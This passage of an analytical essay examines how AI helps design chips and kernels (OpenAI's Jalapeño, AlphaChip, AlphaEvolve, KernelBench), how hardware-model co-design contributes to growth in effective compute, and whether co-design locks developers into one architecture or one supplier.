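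It is also unclear how much of the speed came from AI. In June, OpenAI said that its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". In August it added that AI helped engineers explore alternatives and design, measure and verify in shorter cycles. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the amount of time saved "was very surprising to us", All About Circuits reports. But Broadcom also reuses a lot of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. Shan and colleagues credit OpenAI's spending, pragmatic decisions and skilled team as well as AI. Nobody has designed a similar chip with the same team and no AI, so there is no direct comparison to show how much time AI saved.

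OpenAI plans to begin deployment by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out. Even if AI alone cut the design time from 18 months to nine, it would have shortened the path to first deployment from 31 months to 22, or by 29%, which is within the bound.

### Smaller arithmetic circuits

AI can also improve a chip without saving any time. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI shrank Jalapeño's matrix units by 10% and its vector units by 8%. OpenAI used the freed space to add computing power. If the matrix units take up a third of the chip, which is only a guess, shrinking them by 10% frees about 3% of its area.

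Google reported a similar result earlier with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that asks language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the system had found unnecessary bits in an already highly optimised circuit for matrix multiplication. The system proposed the change in Verilog, the standard language of chip designers, so engineers could read it, and the new circuit had to pass checks that it still computed the same thing. Google put the change into an upcoming TPU. According to a progress report a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system had become a regular tool in TPU design. It had also found better rules for what a cache should discard in two days, a task that used to take people months.

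*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes PrefixRL, a system that designs arithmetic circuits by trial and error. Nvidia says PrefixRL's circuit for adding 64-bit numbers takes up 25% less area than one from standard design software.

Nvidia's biggest reported saving is in labour. Whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its standard cells, the 2,500 to 3,000 tiny circuits from which designers assemble a chip. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, says in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised* that this used to take eight people about ten months, and that a program called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU. This shortens the cycle only if the rest of the project was waiting for the cells, and a large company would probably start on them early, while other teams worked. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design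 task to overnight job*, Dally says that AI is still a long way from designing a chip without human input.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over layout

During layout, designers decide where each part of a chip goes on the silicon. Google began publishing on AI for this stage in 2020, with a system it later named AlphaChip. The system places macros, which are large blocks such as memories, one at a time on a grid. When the layout is complete, a program scores it by circuit density, wiring congestion and estimated wire length. AlphaChip learns from these scores by reinforcement learning, starting with blocks from older chips.

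Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims that AlphaChip produces layouts in hours that match or beat those people produce in weeks or months. Google used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of TPU (v5e, v5p and Trillium), covering a larger share of the chip each time.

Outside researchers could not confirm that AlphaChip beats the alternatives. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since revised with new experiments, tested it on three public chip designs in three manufacturing technologies. They compared it with human experts, with a commercial tool from the company Cadence, and with simulated annealing, an old method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. After completing the layouts in full, they measured the wires. On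 BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in one of the technologies, the results were:

| Method | Total wire length | Computing used (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 33.2 m | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 896 |
| Human expert | 25.9 m | – |
| Commercial tool | 23.1 m | 2.6 |

The commercial tool produced the shortest wires in nearly every test. AlphaChip had better signal timing than annealing in six of nine cases, but longer wires in seven.

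In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), AlphaChip's creators objected that in an earlier version of these tests, the testers had skipped the pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too soon and relied on outdated manufacturing technologies. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the tests with Google's released pre-trained model, up to twice the recommended training and more modern technologies, and reached the same conclusion. On a public test case from Google, their training runs scored better than Google's reference, so the team was probably using the system correctly.

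Google's TPU designs are still private, however, and AlphaChip may do better on blocks similar to those it trained on. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that researchers can't call Google's claims wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Google's use of AlphaChip in TPUs shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have been worse.

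In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the human experts took less than 12 hours per design, and the commercial tool took about 20 minutes on BlackParrot. Google's "weeks or months" presumably includes many rounds of revision as other parts of the chip change. If a good conventional tool can produce each new layout in under an hour, AI can save little time on placing macros. Research on AI placement continues, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the scoring rule from experts' layouts, because the usual scores leave out things that affect the final chip, such as power delivery.

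### Checking the design

Verification, the search for errors before tape-out, is an attractive but risky stage to automate. An AI that wrongly approves a faulty circuit can cause months of delay, more than it would by writing one. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic, in a job listing for its new chip team, describes plans to build simulations in which Claude learns to test chip designs, with an emphasis on formal verification. This method checks a design under every possible combination of conditions instead of a sample. It suits AI because a separate program can check the proof, however the AI arrived at it.

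Ding and Shang, whose joint design of a simulated GPU and its software gave a 2.2-fold gain, apply the same principle to co-design. In their system, an AI agent writes down the open choices and the constraints that keep the result correct. A conventional solver finds the best option, and a verifier checks the agent's constraints. When a proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample and the agent repairs its work. Because the agent works in small steps, the verifier can reuse most of its proofs after a change. On a matrix multiplication program, this reuse made checking 2.51 times as fast in a planned sequence of five steps, but only 1.25 times as fast on a real agent's edits. Ding and Shang tested the parts separately and have not yet run the whole loop on one design.

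### Writing the kernels

A new chip is of little use until it has good kernels, and a new kind of model needs new ones. In 2025, AI could write useful kernels but not the best ones. KernelBench (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 250 tasks in which a language model must write a kernel that is correct and faster than a reference version. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) improved the test and gave the models a better framework, in which they made hundreds of attempts per task and built on the fastest. The best single model, OpenAI's o3-mini, made the code 1.81 times as fast on average, and picking the best result from all the models raised this to 2.01 times. The figure for the agents in the original KernelBench study was 1.05 times.

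METR warned that this didn't amount to automating expert work. The reference code was plain, untuned PyTorch, and the tasks covered only inference on a single H100. The agents couldn't adapt FlashAttention 2, a leading hand-written attention kernel, to new constraints. METR estimated that a frontier laboratory spends about five engineer-years optimising inference for each model architecture, whereas its own project took about four engineer-weeks.

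Laboratories have since reported gains over code that experts had already tuned. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices in an important Gemini kernel, which made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel took only about 5% of the training time, and the same arithmetic limits how much AI can shorten the chip cycle. Google also says that AlphaEvolve cuts the engineering time for such a kernel from weeks to days. Databricks' *Achieving extreme efficiency through specialized GPU kernel generation* reports that AI-written kernels for the Qwen 3.5 122B model ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best in vLLM, a popular program for serving models. vLLM's kernels have to work for many models, so part of that gain comes from writing a separate kernel for each case, which was too laborious for people.

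On Jalapeño, AI-written versions of selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing versions written by human experts. OpenAI says the speedup applies to those blocks, not to the whole model. The chip had existed for only a few months, and experts would probably have improved their versions with more time. Even so, those versions are a far more demanding baseline than METR's untuned PyTorch.

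How quickly AI can write kernels may matter more than how fast those kernels run. OpenAI's team used its coding agent, Codex, to get three open models running well on Jalapeño within two months, though it had not originally planned for them. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek's latent attention until this benchmark, and that Codex wrote them without help from the kernel engineers. Throughput more than doubled at some settings in under two weeks.

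OpenAI also designed the chip expecting AI to program it. On most accelerators, the program specifies exactly which data to move into fast memory and when. Jalapeño's cores instead use caches and depend on fetching data before they need it. Shan and colleagues explain that this avoids fixed delays but makes performance harder to predict. OpenAI accepted this because Codex can try many versions of a kernel for each matrix size and keep the fastest. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, however, describes the immature software as a weak point.

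The bound on the chip cycle also doesn't apply to better kernels, since a company can install them across its whole existing fleet of chips within days. A better circuit has to wait for the next tape-out.

### Factories, memory and power

AI leaves much of the chip cycle untouched, as Jalapeño's schedule shows. By late August 2026, OpenAI had been testing real chips for three months, according to Shan and colleagues, so the first samples probably arrived about six months after tape-out. Manufacturing the silicon and packaging it with memory took up those six months. A revised version with about 25% more performance per watt was already at the factory, and it has to go through the same steps. Production will increase gradually during 2027, with most of the output late in the year, about two years after tape-out.

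OpenAI's next goal is to install 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. A system of 128 chips draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so OpenAI would need about 625 systems, or 80,000 chips, before counting the power for cooling. Each chip needs its own stacks of HBM4, which Nvidia and AMD also buy. The data centres need grid connections or their own generators. Shan and colleagues write that grid delays are often longer than the time needed to build the hardware and the buildings. If AI halved Jalapeño's nine-month design time again, tape-out would come four and a half months sooner, but a late grid connection could easily cancel that gain.

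## How much of the speed of AI progress comes from co-design?

Researchers usually explain the speed of AI progress through effective compute, the product of three terms:

effective compute = spending × performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute, the number of operations in a training run, equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar. Better methods and data reduce the operations a model needs to reach a given level of ability, and algorithmic efficiency measures that reduction. A laboratory that halves the operations it needs can do as much as if it had bought twice the compute, according to an essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter.

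Formulas that multiply separate gains in performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency have no term for co-design, whose gains need a chip and a model that suit each other. FP4 units do nothing for a model that needs FP8 arithmetic, and a training method that tolerates FP4 doesn't speed up the arithmetic on a chip without FP4 units. Either change alone gives no gain, but together they give a factor of 2. Analysts end up crediting that gain to whichever term they calculate last.

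Better kernels cause the same problem. Software improvements let each of Huawei's Ascend chips do about 1.6 times as much training on Pangu Ultra MoE, but they didn't change the chips' rated speed per dollar or the number of operations the model needed.

### Google's training pod, factor by factor

The TPU 8t pod's 121 exaFLOP/s, a figure for FP4, is 2.85 times the Ironwood pod's 42.5, which The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* confirms is for FP8. The Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, and the 8t pod has 9,600, so the gain breaks down into three factors:

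2.85 ≈ 2 (FP4 instead of FP8) × 1.37 (faster chips at equal precision) × 1.04 (more chips)

Because the factors multiply, the fairest way to divide the gain among them is by their logarithms. By this measure, the change of number format accounts for two-thirds of the gain.

The factor of 2 is a real gain for the operations that a model can do in FP4 without training longer or adding weights to recover lost accuracy. ServeTheHome points out that some functions don't map to FP4. If a share f of the operations runs in FP4 and the rest in FP8, FP4 makes the arithmetic 1/(1 − f/2) times as fast, and the pod's advantage over Ironwood shrinks accordingly:

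| Share of operations in FP4 | Gain from FP4 | Pod's gain over Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.8 |

DeepSeek pre-trained V4 in FP8 and introduced FP4 weights only in post-training, so the public evidence for FP4 is weaker for pre-training, the 8t's main use. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 maintains the accuracy of large models but give no measurements.

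FP4 arithmetic also doesn't help when the chip is waiting for data. An 8t pod has about 8% less total memory bandwidth than an Ironwood pod, even though it has more chips. Storing weights in FP4 halves the bytes to read, but Ironwood could also store them that way and convert them to FP8 before computing. Work limited by the interconnect does run faster on 8t, because Google doubled the bandwidth between chips.

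Vahdat says Google built the 8t to cut the development of frontier models from months to weeks. A training run that took 90 days on a full Ironwood pod would take 32 days on an 8t pod if it ran entirely in FP4 and 63 days if it used no FP4, assuming that both pods reach the same share of their peak speed. Google's claim of up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar is close to the 2.73-fold rise in peak speed per chip, so it may include the full factor of 2 from FP4. Google doesn't say which model or number format it used for the comparison.

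### What the trend estimates count

Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar of AI chips sold grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it divided the total peak performance of the chips sold, across 24 types, by what buyers paid in constant dollars. It then fitted an exponential trend to the quarterly figures. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate sales.

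Epoch multiplies each chip's speed by the width of the number format, so an FP4 operation counts half as much as an FP8 operation. This is sensible for comparing chips, but it removes the factor of 2 that a narrower format contributes in a case like the TPU 8t. The estimate also leaves out the effect of kernels because it uses peak speed.

By Epoch's measure, Google's Trillium offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 did in 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times as much, and Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times as much. Part of the advantage of the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use comes from Nvidia's profit, because Epoch uses what customers pay for Nvidia's chips but what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners for TPUs and Trainium. If Nvidia charges 2.5 times what a GB300 would cost on the same basis, its margin explains nearly all of the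 gap with Trillium.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are much less certain. One method picks a benchmark score, finds models that reached it with less and less training compute, and fits a line. Another fits a statistical model that relates compute, capability and release date. The results in Epoch AI's essay range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Laboratories rarely disclose their training compute, the estimates mostly leave out post-training, and much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

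*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given score falls 5- to 10-fold each year. It looks at open models to separate out the effect of competition, then divides by the fall in hardware prices and attributes the remaining gain, about 3-fold a year, to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar figures. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed 4-fold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's figure is for training a model and the figure in *The Price of Progress* is for running one.

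Dividing by hardware prices also hides the effect of co-design. Faster kernels, FP4 weights and smaller KV caches make a model cheaper to run without changing the price of a chip, so their effect stays in the 3-fold remainder that the paper calls algorithmic.

Roodman and Bye's more recent *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates a faster fall in costs than *The Price of Progress*. It calculates the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and finds that this cost falls by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The annual fall ranges from 7- to 10-fold for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

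If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, they explain about 16% of a 13-fold annual fall in cost on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 8.7-fold comes from everything else, including smaller and better-trained models, co-design, and changes in profit margins. Margins could matter a lot, because Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium until competitors catch up. The cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later.

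These estimates allow a rough account of a year's progress. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. Dividing by 1.49 leaves 3.4-fold for spending, which is consistent with Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, where compute spending grows 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. The table uses a cautious and a high figure for algorithmic efficiency. Its shares are calculated on a log scale and rounded.

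| Term | Growth per year | Share if algorithms improve 3-fold | Share if algorithms improve 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.4 | 45% | 31% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 15% | 10% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 or 10 | 41% | 59% |
| Effective compute | 15 or 50 | 100% | 100% |

The spending row is itself what remains after the other factors are taken out. Epoch counts training compute in operations, so when a laboratory moves to a narrower number format or writes better kernels, the same chips perform more operations and the gain appears in the table as extra spending. All three rows therefore include some gains from co-design that the table doesn't show separately.

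### The same chips with better software

DeepSeek-V4's release allowed an unusually clean test of how much software alone improves performance. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks V4-Pro on the same types of chip from the day of its release. The model and the hardware stayed fixed, so any improvement came from software.

On Nvidia's B200, throughput at 50 tokens a second per user rose 1.7-fold in six weeks, from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt. On the B300, it tripled in less than a week, mainly because a new kernel handled many FP4 experts in one launch instead of one launch per expert. AMD's MI355X improved more than 100-fold in under a month, but on the first day it had produced only one or two tokens a second per user, because it couldn't use the model's FP4 weights and much of the work ran on slow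 general-purpose code.

Each new model with unfamiliar parts needs new kernels, so much of the gain only recovers speed that the hardware could have delivered from the start. These factors are therefore not yearly growth rates. Early kernels can also be faulty. In Nvidia's own serving software, the kernel for V4's hyper-connections was written for lists of 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro uses 7,168, and for more than a week it could produce corrupted output without crashing. A laboratory that writes kernels while it designs the model can avoid most of the delay in reaching full speed. On the B200 figures, this would give it up to 1.7 times the throughput at launch, and a smaller advantage as others catch up.

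The same tests give a rough idea of how much the network contributes. On the first day, a GB200 rack delivered up to five times the throughput of B200 servers, which have GPUs of the same generation in groups of eight instead of 72. Part of the difference came from running prefill and decode on separate GPUs. The rest came from spreading V4's experts over more chips, which Nvidia's rack makes possible.

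### Eight accelerators, one family of models

In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared eight accelerators: Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's first Gaudi, and chips from the specialist companies Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq. They ran Llama models on physical machines where they could, and otherwise used calculations or the companies' online services.

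No chip was best at everything. For the small Llama 3.1 8B model with few simultaneous requests, Cerebras needed 23% as much time per token as the H100, Groq 30% and SambaNova 49%. For a larger model with bigger batches, Cerebras lost its lead, and SambaNova, AMD, the TPU and the H100 offered better combinations of speed and energy use. Groq's chips have only 0.23 GB of memory each, so a large model needs hundreds of them. The researchers calculated that Groq was among the best for decode when they ignored communication overhead, but not when they included it.

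Golden and colleagues attribute most of the differences to hardware. Switching off the best software optimisations on the H100 increased its time per token by up to 2.14 times, while 13 successive versions of Groq's software over six months made no significant difference. But the comparison is per system, and one Cerebras wafer has about 63 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so a fourfold advantage in time per token is weak evidence of better value for money.

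Specialisation also has drawbacks that speed tests don't measure. The Cerebras system draws 80% of its rated power when idle, compared with 20% for the Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and has to be busy about a third of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. Running a Llama model on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination, and only versions that Groq's engineers compiled by hand worked.

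Meta didn't design Llama for any of the specialist chips, so the study tests specialised hardware without a matching model. It shows that a chip can be several times faster within a narrow range of workloads, and that its owner has to keep the work within that range to get the speedup. A company that controls both the model and the chip can do this more easily.

### From cheaper compute to more capable models

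Cheaper operations improve a model only indirectly, and researchers have measured some of the steps much better than others.

Co-design speeds progress most directly by allowing larger training runs. Capability rises with training compute, though according to Epoch AI's essay, models also improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little. More compute can also make algorithms more valuable. In experiments described in the essay, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older type of network, in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Each doubling of compute therefore raised the transformer's advantage by about a third. If other innovations behaved this way, a chip that doubled a laboratory's compute would raise its effective compute about 2.7-fold. But these runs were tiny by today's standards, and most of the other innovations in the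 study gave about the same advantage at every scale.

A second route is reinforcement learning, which becomes cheaper with more memory bandwidth. An Epoch AI essay on inference costs argues that this training lets models perform new tasks, largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well. But it says the data on how capability grows with reinforcement-learning compute is thin.

Laboratories can also use cheaper compute to run more experiments and find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Those estimates can show how much compute goes to research, but not how many discoveries an extra experiment brings. Published estimates of how much software progress extra research effort produces are too uncertain to show whether automating research with AI would make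 progress accelerate or fizzle out.

Researchers have better measurements of serving capacity. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents, measured this way, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The ratio of 4.6 to 2.6, about 1.8, is the best outside measurement of chip improvements that suit current models but don't show up in a count of operations. Faster serving lets a model reason for longer at the same cost. It also brings in revenue that can pay for the next training run, though nobody knows how much capability comes from that revenue.

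### Do rivals on general chips keep pace?

A sceptic would argue that spending and algorithms explain nearly all AI progress, since they account for 85% to 90% of the growth in effective compute in the table above. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about 4-fold a year, so more efficient hardware contributed only a factor of about 1.3 a year.

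The sceptic can also point out that Google, which has the longest record of designing chips and models together, had none of the top three models in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra first on Epoch's index of AI capabilities that month with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. OpenAI had no chip of its own in service at the time, and Anthropic divides its work between Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. General-purpose chips are also ahead in raw speed. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's Vera Rubin at 35 PFLOP/s in FP4 and AMD's MI455X at 40, against 12.6 for Google's TPU 8t.

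But Nvidia practises co-design too. It added FP8 and then FP4 units as developers learned to use them, and its 72-GPU racks suit mixture-of-experts models. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, so most developers benefit from this without designing hardware themselves. The close race between laboratories is good evidence that custom chips give no decisive advantage, but weak evidence about how slow progress would be if no chip maker had adapted to AI models.

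A private advantage would also be hard to see. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lab whose chips are twice as good for its models is only about three months ahead. If it grows 50-fold, the lead is about two months. Differences in data, spending and release dates can easily hide a lead of that size.

A rough estimate of the shared benefit can start with number formats. By Epoch AI's measure, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, not counting gains from narrower formats. Going from the P100's FP16 to the GB300's FP4 could add at most another factor of 4 over those nine years, or a factor of 1.17 a year. Li's ratio of 1.8 is a reasonable high estimate, although it covers only one year and only running agents, and it includes some memory and network improvements that would have happened anyway.

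These figures imply that co-design accounts for 6% to 21% of the growth in effective compute if that growth is 15-fold, and 4% to 15% if it is 50-fold. In the 15-fold case, a year's progress would have taken about 13 to 15 months without co-design. Counting model features such as DeepSeek's compressed attention would raise these shares, but those features would have saved memory on almost any accelerator.

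## Does co-design lock developers into one kind of model or one supplier?

Co-design helps only while a model runs on a chip that suits it, so a developer who changes either one loses some of the gain. If the loss is large, it can lead to two kinds of lock-in. Architectural lock-in means the whole field keeps to one kind of model because the chips suit it. Supplier lock-in means one developer stays with one chip maker because moving its software would cost too much. Either can exist without the other. For example, every laboratory could build transformers and still switch freely between chip makers.

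### The hardware lottery

The best-known account of architectural lock-in is the computer scientist Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). The title refers to cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main historical case is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had most of the necessary parts, including backpropagation, the method that works out how to correct each weight. But they had to run their networks on CPUs, which fetch data through a single channel to memory and are poor at multiplying matrices. Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s, but mostly for Prolog and LISP, the logic-oriented languages that then dominated AI. Neural networks became practical only after researchers began training them on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train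 a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker worries that specialised chips will repeat this history. Capsule networks, a design for computer vision, were meant to handle rotated objects better. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because they perform unusual operations between the matrix multiplications. Chip designers have little reason to speed up such operations. Hooker cites an estimate that a chip is worth making only if it will be used for more than three years, so designers favour operations that are already popular.

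The argument is hard to prove because, as Hooker concedes, nobody can observe what would have happened on different hardware. An idea may be unpopular because it is worse. Neural networks are a persuasive example partly because they eventually succeeded, but nobody knows whether capsule networks would succeed on hardware that suited them. Neural networks were also delayed for more than two decades, not permanently excluded.

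### State-space models

Two current alternatives to the standard transformer can be used to test the argument. The first is the state-space model, which keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with every token. By contrast, a transformer's KV cache grows with the text. The best-known state-space model is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023.

Serving such a model suits today's chips better than serving a transformer does. The hypothetical chip from the roofline example reached only 29% of its peak when 500 requests each had a 1 GB cache. Suppose that three layers in four keep a small state instead, which cuts the cache to about 0.25 GB per request:

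500 × 800 billion operations ÷ (200 GB + 500 × 0.25 GB) ≈ 1,230 operations per byte

That is 62% of the 2,000 the chip needs to run at its peak, and the caches fill 125 GB instead of 500.

Training was harder, because the first Mamba updated its state through a long chain of small steps that left a GPU's matrix units mostly idle. Gu and Dao kept the basic idea but changed the design to suit the hardware. Their second version, in 2024, simplified how the state changes from token to token so that most of the work became matrix multiplication, and they reported that its core layer ran two to eight times as fast.

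The remaining weakness of state-space models has little to do with chips. They keep only a state of fixed size, so they can discard information that turns out to matter later, while a transformer can look back at any earlier token. Developers therefore usually build hybrids, which keep ordinary attention in some layers. Hybrids have reached production. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B replaces attention in some layers with gated delta networks, which also keep a state of fixed size. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia invented these layers, so the dominant chip maker has helped develop an alternative to standard attention.

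New layers still need new kernels, which don't become available for every chip at once. Quilici and colleagues replayed long coding sessions on several types of GPU and found that, at 90 tokens a second per user, Qwen3.5 ran more than 20 times as well on Nvidia's chips as on AMD's, using the same serving program, SGLang. Differences between the chips themselves can't account for a gap that large, because AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 on performance per dollar for part of the range on another new model, Kimi K3. A developer who departs from the standard transformer may therefore become more dependent on Nvidia for a while.

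### Text diffusion

A diffusion model for text writes a block of tokens at once, starting from placeholders and revising the block over several passes. This also suits current chips, at least for one user. Suppose the hypothetical chip's model of 400 billion weights writes 256 tokens at a time and needs 16 passes. Each pass takes 40 milliseconds because reading the weights takes that long, and the arithmetic for 256 tokens, done at the same time, takes only about 20.

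16 passes × 40 ms = 640 ms for 256 tokens, or 400 tokens a second

An ordinary model on the same chip gives a single user 25 tokens a second. But the diffusion model does 16 times as much arithmetic for each token it delivers, so with enough users to fill the chip, its total output is at most about 780 tokens a second, compared with 12,500 for the ordinary model. Diffusion uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while data arrives from memory, so a company that already keeps those units busy with large batches gains nothing from it. Multi-token prediction has also narrowed diffusion's speed advantage over ordinary models.

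Diffusion language models have also had quality problems. In 2025 Google DeepMind showed an experimental diffusion version of Gemini that wrote well over 1,000 tokens a second. It did about as well as a small conventional Gemini model on programming tests but clearly worse on science questions. Google designs both its chips and its models, so it could escape the hardware lottery more easily than most companies, but it still built the TPU 8i around the KV caches of reasoning models.

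Quality and the cost of serving many users explain more of the lag in state-space and diffusion models than the chips do. But a hardware lottery could still operate earlier, by limiting which ideas get tested at full scale. Both kinds of model became competitive in forms that consist mostly of matrix multiplication, and ideas that can't take such a form rarely get that test. Hooker's example is removing individual weights scattered across a model, which compresses it very effectively but leaves an irregular pattern that accelerators handle badly.

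### Chips for a single architecture

Some companies deliberately design chips for only one kind of model. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. Etched argued that leaving out a GPU's general-purpose parts makes room for many more multipliers. The risk is that transformer designs keep changing. Between V3 and V4, DeepSeek moved from latent attention to sparse attention and then to compressed sparse attention, and each step added operations that earlier chips handled poorly.

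Such chips can also restrict the shape of a model. Shan and colleagues note that the very large systolic arrays in Etched's chips, like those in TPUs and Trainium, may need large batches or dimensions that divide evenly by the array's size. For example, a matrix 300 numbers wide needs two passes through an array 256 wide, and uses on average only 59% of the array's width.

Taalas, another start-up, goes further and wires the weights of one particular model into the silicon, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from external memory. In early 2026 it presented a chip for Llama 3.1 8B that, by its own figures, generated about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months.

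That speed matters because the model can't improve afterwards. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If a hard-wired chip were ten times as cheap to run at launch, newer models on newer general chips would catch up in about 11 months:

log 10 ÷ log 13 ≈ 0.9 years

Hard-wiring therefore makes most sense for tasks where a small model is already good enough, such as transcribing speech. It would be a poor choice for a frontier laboratory, which replaces its models every few months.

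### What a developer has to rewrite

A trained model is a file of numbers with a description of its layers, and any chip with enough memory can store it. Switching to a different chip is expensive mainly because developers have to adapt the software that surrounds the model.

Developers who switch chips must first move their kernels. According to *Kaizen* (2026), a study of AI-translated scientific software, moving a CUDA kernel means finding equivalents for the way it organises threads, manages memory and synchronises its work. Often programmers have to change the method as well. The standard GPU kernel for a mixture of experts sorts tokens by the expert they need, but TPUs are slow at sorting and the kernel can't overlap communication with computation. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) describes a version by Google's engineers that sends out the tokens for one expert per chip at a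 time, which they reported ran three to four times as fast. The serving program vLLM keeps KV caches in scattered blocks of memory, which TPUs also handle badly, so the TPU kernel fetches the next request's blocks while it computes the current one.

Code for distributed training can fail for less obvious reasons. In many PyTorch programs, one process does a little extra work, such as keeping a log. XLA, the TPU compiler, works best when every chip runs exactly the same program, and Google's older PyTorch software for TPUs required this, so developers had to find and remove every such difference. Patel and colleagues report that several research teams at Meta used that software from 2020 to 2023, and that Meta then cancelled its TPU contracts.

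Switching chips also changes the numerics. Chips support different number formats, which is why Huawei converted DeepSeek-R1 from FP8 to INT8, and they add numbers in different orders, which alters the rounding. The developer has to check that the model still trains stably and that its answers are as good as before.

Debugging tools are the last part and perhaps the easiest to underestimate. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written kernels on six kinds of chip, checked results in three ways on Nvidia's hardware but only two elsewhere, because the other chips had no equivalent tool for recording what had run. Google's TPU compiler was still closed-source in November 2025, and Patel and colleagues write that even advanced users couldn't work out what was going wrong in their programs.

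### From failing functions to native PyTorch

The best-known measurement of portability is now mostly of historical interest. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) used the tests supplied with three AI frameworks to check about 65 functions from each on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU. They chose each framework's 20 most used functions and a random sample of the rest. The table gives the share of functions that failed at least one test.

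| Framework | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

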